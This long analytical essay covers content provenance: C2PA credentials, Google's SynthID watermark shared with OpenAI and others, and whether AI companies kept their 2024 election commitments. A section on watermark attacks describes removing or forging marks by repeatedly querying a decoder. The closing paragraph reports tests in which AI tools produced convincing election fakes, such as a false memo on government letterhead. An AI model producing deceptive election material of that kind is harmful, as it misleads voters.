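The most direct count available comes from Metawatch, an IPTC crawler that fetches images from websites and inspects their metadata. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* shows that 15 of the 6,845 images in its latest sample, from 1 July 2026, had credentials, or 0.22%. The share was 0.09% in May and reached its present level by mid-June. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. The other sites with credentials were news outlets, in countries including Kazakhstan, Chad, Nepal and Japan. IPTC does not explain how it chose the sites, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole web or even for news. It also leaves out social media, where most AI-made pictures circulate.

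Thirteen of the 15 credentials passed every check. One failed because someone had changed the image after signing, which IPTC says usually happens when a delivery network recompresses the file, and the other because its certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. On these news sites, credentials more often marked pictures from an AI company than photographs straight from a camera, although the founders had built the standard largely for such photographs.

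In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives the same figure for the size of its whole community. That figure probably counts organisations and people who support the standard, including many with no product that uses it.

Progress is easier to see in hardware. Leica shipped the first camera with the standard in 2023, and Sony released a system for signing video in October 2025, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. The British government's communications service reported in October 2026 that it was testing credentials on some of its content.

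At a June 2026 event covered by Tech Policy Press, participants said the standard was difficult for newsrooms to implement successfully because it affects every step of producing a story. A photo can pass through a camera, an editing program, an archive and a publishing system before readers see it, and any of these can remove the credential if it doesn't support the standard.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) gives another reason. PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer why support was arriving so slowly, and found that many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system while publishers were waiting for cameras, which is the assurance problem from the previous section. The article also criticises Samsung because its Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to photos with AI edits. PetaPixel would prefer every real photo to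 be signed, and shares IPTC's hope that a missing credential will become a warning sign.

### Objections and replies

The sharpest objection to signing real photos is about privacy. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that cameras and software can automatically record precise locations and details about creators, and that any system supporting the standard can read and exchange this information. Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work, but this may endanger others, such as people who document abuses. Goldman (2025) reported on the study in *Fortune* just after Google announced the Pixel 10 feature.

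C2PA describes the standard as opt-in, and its rules let people remove some sensitive information from a credential. The core specification no longer defines how to express a person's identity. A separate group handles that, so a credential can show that a Leica camera took a picture without naming the photographer.

Kaye and Dixon accept that these protections exist but warn that companies may override them when they build products. They note that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes people losing control over personal information and others using the system to suppress speech. Masnick (2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which an opt-in rule fails. A documentary filmmaker agrees to use software that supports the standard only because her distributors require it and she would lose them if she refused. She gives her name, email address and country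 when she installs it, and later wants to send damaging footage to reporters anonymously. WITNESS is itself a general member of C2PA.

The privacy objection also conflicts with that hope, because the standard will become less optional as it succeeds, and people who withhold a credential for their own safety would come under suspicion. Kaye and Dixon say that a missing credential can already lower the trust that C2PA-based systems give a file.

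A second objection is that companies promise too much. *Digital Provenance*, a review of the field by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against exaggerating what these systems can do for security. A correctly signed photograph can still mislead, and Rubinlake adds that audiences who read a badge as a guarantee of truth will have false confidence.

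C2PA can fairly say that it avoids judging provenance information as good or bad in its specification. In its publicity, however, it tells the public they can trust that the information "was captured correctly" because a trusted product signed it. Whether the information was captured correctly depends on how well the product works, and in the first phase of the conformance programme the makers vouched for that themselves.

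Security researchers have also challenged the design. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically, and concluded that the current specifications fail to achieve the security goals C2PA claims for them. They warn that relying on the standard too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. One of them works at the NSA, which stressed the importance of widespread adoption in January 2025 guidance written with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others. Conformance testing can't answer this criticism, because a product that follows a flawed specification will have the same flaws. C2PA would have to change the specification and then get its members to update their products.

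In its account of 2025, the initiative defends the slow pace as deliberate, saying that an open standard written by many industries takes longer than a single company's product but is the only kind that others will adopt. The history partly supports this, since rivals did join a standard that none of them owned. But some of the time was spent waiting, as the camera makers' answers to PetaPixel show, and AI image generators spread across the world while C2PA was still working out how to certify a product. The initiative also credits laws on AI disclosure with speeding up adoption in 2025, though it insists that regulation did not create its mission.

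## Why did competitors adopt Google's watermark?

Because C2PA publishes its format, a company that attaches Content Credentials doesn't depend on any single rival. A shared watermark is harder to accept, because someone has to guard the decoder, and that party decides who can check for the mark. Until 2026, the big developers mostly built tools that detected only their own output. Then OpenAI, one of Google's closest rivals, began adding the SynthID watermark to its images, and by October one website could recognise media from four companies.

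### An early contest to detect any fake

Companies first tried to cooperate on detection without watermarks. In September 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft, academics from eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies on responsible practice. Entrants had to build a classifier to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the contest ran from December 2019 to the end of March 2020, offered $1 million in prizes and attracted 2,114 participants.

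Facebook supplied the data, which was expensive to make. The company paid 3,426 actors to appear in videos and used more than 800 graphics processors to train face-swapping models (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). Entrants received about 119,000 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake, and could compare their progress on a public leaderboard. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that entrants never saw. Half of these were fake, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Half came from the internet, and the rest showed actors who were not in the training data. The organisers also altered many clips, for example by adding dog-face filters.

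The best model on the public leaderboard was 82.56% accurate. The winning entry, by Selim Seferbekov, ranked fourth on that leaderboard and was 65.18% accurate on the hidden clips. Dolhansky and colleagues also compared the two kinds of hidden clip using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a model that rates every clip 50% likely to be fake scores 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the actors' clips but 0.66 on the internet clips, so on real-world videos it was barely better than rating every clip 50%. Ding and colleagues found much the same weakness in image detectors six years later.

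Seferbekov had to publish his code to claim the prize. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, expected his engineers to borrow ideas from the code but not to use it directly, partly because people might work out how to trick it. The contest therefore gave the industry a public dataset and a common way to compare detectors, but not a detector that Facebook expected to use. The dataset fits Hirshleifer's best-shot case, since one company could pay for it and everyone could use it. Researchers still run such contests, and *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes one with 337 participants that tested detectors on degraded images.

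### OpenAI's detector for its own pictures

A developer can make detection easier by looking only for its own output. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced a classifier that estimated whether its image generator DALL·E 3 had made an image. In the company's internal tests, it recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI. It also attributed 5 to 10% of images from other companies' generators to DALL·E 3 and did not flag the rest, so it was of little use to a journalist checking a fake made with another company's generator.

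According to Quartz, David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said concern about elections was driving much of this work. But OpenAI gave access only to testers who applied, such as research labs and journalism nonprofits. Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image* explains that the company considered both open and closed access and chose a slow release after withdrawing an earlier text classifier that missed its accuracy goals.

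OpenAI also announced in 2024 that it was developing watermarks that would be hard to remove. It had already added one to Voice Engine, its custom voice model. But Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that the company had still not released the watermark it had announced for images. OpenAI adopted Google's watermark seven months later.

### How the encoder and decoder learn to work together

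Google DeepMind launched SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a trial for cloud customers using its Imagen image generator, according to PPC Land. It later extended the system to audio and video, and to text by a separate method. The audio encoder hides the watermark in the sound wave. SynthID marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so a check may find a watermark in ten seconds of the sound and none in the picture.

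Gowal and colleagues explain how they train the image version. The encoder, which adds the mark, and the decoder, which looks for it, learn together:

1. The encoder takes an image and produces a copy with small changes.
2. The training software applies random edits, such as cropping or compression, to the copy and to the original.
3. The decoder gives each version a score for whether it carries the mark.
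4. The software adjusts both networks to make the decoder's mistakes rarer, without letting the copy look too different from the original.

In symbols, let x be the image, f(x) the encoder's copy, τ the edit and g the decoder. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier to find after editing but also easier to see. To check that a version is invisible enough, DeepMind's staff compare the original and the marked copy side by side and try to pick the marked one. They aim to be right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

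The researchers also train the networks to hide and recover the payload, the message that identifies a picture's source. A longer payload is harder to hide and recover. SynthID-O, the variant for partner companies, holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

After training, the researchers choose the score above which the decoder reports a mark. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more marked images. The researchers can also define a middle range of scores for which the decoder gives no verdict.

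DeepMind chose to mark finished pictures mainly so that one system could cover everything Google's many models produce. This also made the watermark easy to share, because a competitor can mark its pictures without showing Google how its generator works. Some other watermarks work inside the image generator, so each new generator may need its own detector.

### Why Google guards the detector

An attacker may want to remove a watermark so that a fake passes as real, or forge one so that a real photograph seems to come from an AI company. Both are easier with a copy of the decoder. The attacker can change a picture slightly, check the decoder's new score, and repeat until the watermark disappears or appears. Without a copy, the attacker can send many pictures to a checking website and use the answers to train an imitation decoder. Limiting the number of checks makes this slower and more expensive.

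The encoder needs protection too, because anyone who can run it can compare a picture before and after marking to learn what the mark looks like. Each partner that receives the watermark can make these comparisons, so sharing it carries some risk for Google. Gowal and colleagues also warn that when a company releases several similar models, attackers can practise on one to defeat another. DeepMind can update the decoder when it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the marks in pictures already online.

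Some attackers work from marked images alone. PPC Land describes one such project, which Alosh Denny published in March 2026. Denny analysed about 123,000 images from Google's Gemini, found repeating patterns at fixed frequencies, and built a tool to weaken them. By Denny's own measurements, the tool weakened the pattern by 91% without visible damage to the images. That figure describes the strength of the pattern, not the share of images that would escape Google's detector. The same knowledge could help someone forge the mark.

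Gowal and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures as a possible solution, since they would let the public check a watermark without the secrets needed to create one. They leave this to future work and expect it to need a larger payload.

### How often the detector is right

The best public figures come from Google. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, each at its harshest setting. With the cut-off set so that 0.1% of unmarked images would raise a false alarm, the decoder found 99.72% of the marked images. The next best system, Meta's openly available Watermark Anything, found 83.37%. The better version of Adobe's TrustMark found about 69%, and Microsoft's InvisMark about 60%. On combinations of edits, the hardest test, SynthID-O found 98.06% and Watermark Anything 55.96%.

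These results gave other companies a good reason to prefer Google's watermark to the free ones. But the developers were testing their own system, and they tested it against ordinary edits, not people trying to defeat it. Finding the mark is also easier than reading the payload. After the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder recovered 89.46% of the payload's bits, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong before any error correction. A shared detector may therefore find SynthID in a picture without identifying whose it is.

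Tests by outsiders in 2026 were smaller and measured other things. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) used OpenAI's checking tool on 200 images from the company's GPT-Image-2 model that people had posted on X. The tool found SynthID in 36 of them (18%) and in none of the images made without AI. The share was low mainly because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, and the first marked images appeared on 25 April. The test supports Google's claim that false alarms are rare but can't show how often the decoder misses a mark. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image after someone photographed it on a screen.

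### One shared detector or ten separate ones

Even very accurate detectors raise many false alarms when marked files are rare, as Jia and colleagues showed with an example about forensic classifiers. A platform gets even more false alarms if it has to run a separate detector for every company.

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 files, 1,000 of which (1%) carry a watermark. A single detector with SynthID-O's error rates would find 997 of them and wrongly flag 99 (0.1%) of the 99,000 unmarked files. Of its 1,096 alarms, 91% would be correct.

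Suppose that ten companies each use their own watermark and the same 1,000 marked files are spread among them. The platform runs all ten detectors on every file and treats any alarm as a positive result. An unmarked file has a 99.9% chance of passing each detector, so its chance of passing all ten is 0.999^10, or about 99.0%. About 1.0% of unmarked files therefore raise at least one false alarm.

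| | Marked files flagged | Unmarked files flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared detector | 997 | 99 | 91% |
| Ten separate detectors | 997 | 986 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that all ten detectors are as accurate as SynthID-O was in Google's test, and that their errors are independent. Real detectors might make some of the same mistakes, for instance on images with unusual textures. If they always made the same ones, the figure would stay at 91%. The platform could make each detector ten times stricter, which would bring the false alarms back to about 99, but it would miss more marked files.

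The result also depends heavily on how common marked files are. If 10% of files carried a mark, 99% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 92% for ten detectors. Checking websites are probably closer to this case than platforms that scan everything, because people tend to upload files they already suspect. At the other extreme, Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million videos might be face swaps. At one in a million, even one detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each file it correctly flagged.

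Developers that share a watermark may still need more than one detector over time. When Google improves its encoder, content with the old watermark stays in circulation, so Gowal and colleagues expect to have to detect several versions at once.

### From a shared watermark to a shared detector

Google's first public-facing detector covered only its own products. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced it in May 2025, when Google had marked more than 10 billion items. Journalists and researchers had to join a waiting list, and the *SynthID Detector onboarding form* asked journalists for a work email address at a news or verification organisation. By then, Google's only partner for the watermark was the chip company Nvidia, which used it on videos from its Cosmos models. In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced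 that anyone could check an image for Google's mark in the app. Google limits users to about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files a day.

The larger group formed on 19 May 2026. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* named OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as companies bringing the SynthID watermark to more of their output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* described the OpenAI partnership as the first time a major rival would embed the watermark. OpenAI started with images and added the watermark to some audio at the end of July.

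For almost five months, Google and OpenAI used the same kind of watermark without a common public detector. Gemini recognised only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website recognised only marks from OpenAI's tools (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple will follow soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Later that month, Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that Apple was adding the watermark to Image Playground pictures and some AI-edited photos. ElevenLabs is missing from the detector's list, although Google had named it as a partner in May.

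| Tool | Available from | What it recognises | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image classifier | May 2024 | DALL·E 3 images | Approved researchers and journalism nonprofits |
| SynthID Detector, first version | May 2025 | Google's marks | Journalists and researchers from a waiting list |
| Gemini app | November 2025 | Google's marks | Anyone, with daily limits |
| OpenAI's checking tool | May 2026 | OpenAI's marks and credentials | Anyone |
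| SynthID Detector, public version | October 2026 | Marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |

According to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), the number of watermarked images and videos had grown eighteenfold since the first version of the detector. That number combines Google's output with its partners', so it doesn't show how much the partners have contributed.

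*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector site sets daily limits and forbids bulk checking by software. The site deletes each upload after giving a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. For audio and video, it identifies the segments that carry a mark. Google warns that, very rarely, the detector finds a mark in a file that never had one. Google publishes no accuracy rate for the site.

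Platforms need a detection service that can handle high volumes. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that Google is testing one with companies including Snap, Shutterstock and Canva. Google says the service can recognise content from its own and other popular models. OpenAI also offers automated checks, but for its own output.

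### Cheap to join, but on Google's terms

OpenAI said it adopted SynthID because it wanted a mark that would survive when a picture lost its metadata. It could have waited until its own image watermark was ready, but Google's was available, performed well and worked with any generator. Time was also short. The heise online article *Finally uniform AI labeling* pointed out that the EU's AI law would require companies to mark their output from August 2026, less than three months after the announcement.

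In the adding-up game, a firm marks its output without encouragement if its costs are low enough. Google lowered its rivals' costs by doing the research first, which it had reason to do anyway because it needed a watermark for its own products. The case comes close to Olson's "privileged" group.

Google also gains when competitors join. It runs YouTube, Search and Chrome, so it has to deal with other companies' synthetic media. YouTube automatically labels videos when it finds SynthID or a credential that declares AI use, PPC Land reports. Each new partner lets Google's services recognise more of the synthetic media they carry. The partnerships also help Google with regulators. Massin (2026) cited them in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* when Google signed the EU transparency code, which will require signatories to make their detectors work together.

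The partners get a cheap watermark but much less say than C2PA's steering members, who have one vote each. Google decides who can use the shared detector, how many files they can check and when to change it. In their announcements, neither Google nor OpenAI gives a price or duration for the partnership, or explains what would happen to the decoder if the partnership ended. OpenAI keeps some independence by running its own checking tool. It could also stop marking new pictures fairly easily, because SynthID sits outside the generator, but the watermarks in pictures it had already marked would be readable only with a matching decoder.

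Sharing one watermark also concentrates the technical risk, because an attack that defeats SynthID could affect all the partners at once. But smaller or newer watermarking efforts may be weaker to begin with. EBU cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's new public detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

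Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has a detector for its own family of apps. Meta and TikTok sit on C2PA's steering committee with Google and OpenAI, but Google's shared detector doesn't read Meta's or ByteDance's marks. A journalist who gets a negative result from Google's site still has to try Meta's and TikTok's. Nvidia is a SynthID partner, but it has also built a forensic classifier for broadcasters and news agencies that isn't limited to video from particular models.

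## Did companies keep the promises they made for the 2024 elections?

C2PA's members promise one another little more than to pay a fee and follow some patent rules. Many of the same companies have made promises to the public about marking and detecting synthetic media, first at the White House in July 2023 and then at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. A company that made those promises and then did nothing would be defecting rather than just staying out. It is hard to tell whether any did, because most of the promises were only to try, and nobody was assigned to check.

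### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Apple joined in July 2024.

The fifth of the companies' eight commitments was about synthetic media. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to develop "robust" provenance records, watermarks or both for AI-made audio and visual content. They also agreed to provide tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular file, and to work with industry peers on a common technical framework.

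The first seven companies' commitments were narrow, applying only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 as the benchmark for images. Each company had to mark output only from systems it introduced after developing its watermark, so a company that was slow to develop one had longer before the promise took effect. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies to account.

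### What the companies signed in Munich

On 16 February 2024, 20 companies signed the elections accord at the Munich Security Conference. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year. Six more companies had signed by mid-May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections. Will they live up to their pledges?*, and the total eventually reached 27.

The accord covered convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake what candidates, election officials or other key figures look like, say or do, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It left out text and models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The full text on the AI Elections Accord's website, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists eight steps.

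| What the companies agreed to do | How much room the wording leaves |
|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risks, including provenance methods | "Working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate" |
| Assess their models for election risks | No method, and no duty to publish the results |
| Detect deceptive content on their platforms | "Seeking to detect" it, by methods that "might include" several examples |
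| Respond to the content they detect | "Seeking to appropriately address" it |
| Work across the industry | Sharing best practices, but only "exploring pathways" to share tools and signals |
| Tell the public what they are doing | "For instance", by publishing their policies |
| Consult civil society and academics | "Continuing to engage" with them |
| Help the public recognise deception | "Supporting efforts", with several examples |

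The accord's promises were so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. A platform that looked for deceptive fakes and missed all of them would still have been "seeking to detect" them. The signatories also agreed to act "in line with their own policies and practices", so a platform could leave a deceptive clip online without breaking a promise if its policy allowed the clip. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the accord was "not attempting to try to impose a straitjacket on everybody". O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the companies did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. They thought the vagueness and lack of binding requirements had probably helped win over such a varied group.

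Signing, like joining C2PA, therefore carried Low Exposure in Askell and colleagues' sense. But the accord's vagueness also made it a weaker source of trust, because companies had little reason to expect marking from rivals that could keep their promise without marking anything.

The final list of signatories on the Munich Security Conference's page for *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* includes most of the big Western AI developers and several large platforms, such as TikTok, Snap and LinkedIn. It also includes the chip designer Arm, the security firm McAfee and Intuit, which makes tax software. The count of 27 signatories slightly overstates the breadth of support, since LinkedIn and GitHub signed separately from their parent, Microsoft. The Munich Security Conference (2024) said at the launch that each commitment applied only where it was relevant to a company's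 services.

X was the surprise signatory, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams and an earlier announcement of the accord had not mentioned the company. Its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, said X would work with its peers against AI threats while protecting free speech. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, did not sign.

The Brennan Center (2024), a left-leaning law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that half of the first 20 signatories had made similar promises to the White House the previous summer, and that nobody could tell how far they had kept them. It asked for monthly reports on things like how many staff worked on the problem and how much AI-made content each company had removed. It also hoped that Google would share SynthID with the other signatories. Google named two of them, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, as SynthID partners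 in May 2026, long after the accord's end date.

### What the companies reported

The signatories had three main opportunities to report on what they had done. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord's website published progress updates that September. On 18 December, the Brennan Center asked all 27 for a written statement of the specific actions they had taken, including anything new since their earlier reports. It also asked for links to public evidence and suggested that companies address each commitment separately.

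The Brennan Center published the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) and explained its method in an appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). For each report, the researchers rated every commitment as met, partly met, or not met. A company got the top rating if it described specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples. The researchers were stricter where the accord's wording was firm, and they exempted companies from commitments that didn't fit their business. The overall table shows each company's best rating from the three reports.

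This method was generous because the researchers took each company's account as truthful and didn't check it against outside information. Even so, many companies provided little to rate. While 85% of signatories sent Warner some information, fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. On average, the reports addressed between five and six of the eight commitments (66.4%).

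Companies understood the request very differently, judging by their published replies. Amazon (2025) described its general approach to responsible AI without mentioning elections, though it did report that its Nova models put invisible watermarks in images and video and that the image model also attached C2PA metadata. Arm sent one paragraph about its work with C2PA. Google referred the researchers to its existing update on the accord, then went through the White House commitments one by one. Under the commitment on marking, it listed signing the elections accord as one of its achievements.

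The amount of detail a company gave about its work affected its rating. The Brennan Center rated Google's commitment on public education as partly met when the company's website update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms. Google's letter to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to fact-checking and media literacy, received the top rating. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Stability AI cited its membership in the Content Authenticity Initiative as evidence that it was working with the rest of the industry.

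Every "not met" rating was given for missing information, without evidence that the company had broken a promise. In 65.5% of cases the company had submitted no report, and in the other 34.5% its report had skipped the commitment. Anthropic, for example, received a "not met" rating because its letter to Warner covered only seven of the eight commitments. Not reporting is a poor sign from companies that had promised transparency, but the accord let them meet that promise by publishing their policies and did not require them to answer a senator or a think tank.

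The Brennan Center concluded that outsiders often could not verify a company's progress, even when the company reported a lot of it. The accord set no common measures, gave civil society groups no formal role and provided for no audits. The centre argued that companies had gained goodwill by signing without having to show what they did afterwards. It proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits overseen by a board of outside experts, which would make the accord more like the nuclear industry's inspections than a pledge.

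The promise to share tools and signals required the most cooperation between rivals, and there is little evidence that companies kept it. They could cite their membership in groups they had already joined, such as C2PA. The shared detector of October 2026 came from Google's partnerships, not from the accord.

### A scorecard for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. Four were about synthetic media: whether a company marked its audio, marked its images and video, offered a way to check for its own content, and worked with others on a shared framework. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

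Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The commitment on synthetic media had the highest average, 92%. Fourteen companies scored 100% on it, but many of them passed automatically because they had no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee. Apple scored zero on the synthetic media commitment, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

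Full marks did not require much, and OpenAI got them before it had released its promised image watermark. The commitment accepted either provenance records or watermarks, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. A high score therefore means that a company had published evidence of a marking system, but not that most of its output carried a mark. Measuring how much did would require testing the products.

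Low scores need the same caution, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have done the work without disclosing it. Both studies measured what companies disclosed, although Wang and colleagues used a narrower source than the Brennan Center, which could also read private replies.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, its higher scores partly reflect what those companies were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what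 they did differently because of it.

### Did the accord reduce the harm in 2024?

People had expected much worse. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. Fake audio had also been used in election campaigns before the companies met in Munich. Automated calls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the primary. Just before Slovakia's election, people shared a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote.

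PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that the expected flood of AI-generated election disinformation never came. False claims about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines did go viral in the United States, but mostly through old methods such as text posts and real footage out of context. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". The Brennan Center, which had warned about the danger, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI-made disinformation changing the outcome of a major election. Warner wrote in a 2026 letter, published by his office as *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, that the malicious uses of AI in 2024 had "largely failed" to affect the elections in a meaningful way.

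Few figures are available on how common synthetic media was in the 2024 elections, and one of them covers only paid advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 total below about $62,000, which is very little for American campaigns. However, the figure leaves out unpaid posts and doesn't separate deceptive ads from harmless ones.

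We would expect limited harm whether the accord had worked or done nothing. Most people who wanted to mislead voters had cheaper methods that worked. Those who wanted to use AI could turn to Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, or a freely downloadable model. The small number of fakes is therefore probably due more to low demand than to the signatories' precautions.

Some of the precautions also had origins outside the accord. OpenAI had announced its election policies in January 2024, and Google joined C2PA eight days before the signing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was limiting its video generator, Sora, to testers that spring, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not expect to release it before an election that year. Google was offering its video generator, Veo, only to selected creators. Limiting access to these products may have prevented more deception than any label,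 but none of the accord's eight steps required it.

The limited harm from election fakes is only weak evidence that the accord worked. As a rough illustration, suppose limited harm was 90% likely if the accord worked and 80% likely if it had no effect. Someone who began with even odds that it worked should then raise their estimate only to about 53% after seeing little harm. Better evidence would compare how often people used signatories' and non-signatories' tools to make election fakes, and how many attempts each company blocked. The Brennan Center asked for figures of this kind in 2024, but the accord did not require anyone to publish them.

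The accord may still have had some value as a way to put pressure on companies. It gave Warner a list of companies to question and a text to quote, and most of them answered. In his 2026 letter, he described the accord and C2PA, along with state laws, as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media.

### The 2026 midterms without an accord

The signatories had committed to their eight steps only "through 2024". The Munich Security Conference organised a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a round table in February 2025, but its page on the accord lists no renewal. Twenty-four American civil society groups sent technology executives an open letter on 17 June 2026, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking them to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections. This request suggests that the companies had not already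 done so. The groups also complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

In March, Warner had tried to get companies to take more specific steps than those in the accord. He wrote to 17 companies, this time including Midjourney and Musk's AI company, xAI. He asked developers to share their detection methods or internal classifiers with platforms, rival developers and trusted news organisations, and to set up rapid-response channels so that independent media could check suspicious files.

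Companies mostly made their own plans. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared what the companies had published by June.

| Company | Signed the 2024 accord | Published plans for the 2026 midterms, by June |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Marks its images with SynthID and credentials, offers a checking tool, bans mass campaign messaging |
| Anthropic | Yes | Bans deceptive election uses and tests its models for them; makes no image, audio or video generators |
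| Google | Yes | Marks its AI output with SynthID; gives no details on what its generators will refuse to make |
| Meta | Yes | Labels AI use in ads and reads credentials; gives no details on safeguards in its own AI products |
| Microsoft | Yes | No update for this election |
| xAI | No, although X did | No clear election policy |

The plans overlap a good deal. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic both used voting information from the same nonprofit, Democracy Works. But Bernard found no joint commitment in the plans that a company could break. On 3 November, the day of the vote, Newton's *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026), in the technology newsletter Platformer, described the labs' latest preparations as the return of an old playbook.

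Some safeguards improved while others got weaker. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Brennan Center's tests of popular AI tools between February and August and again in October. All six chatbots in the first part of the study refused to endorse false claims about elections. But when the researchers asked for fake images, video and audio, every tool they tried produced something convincing, such as a memo on government letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes as AI-made, even images they had generated themselves.

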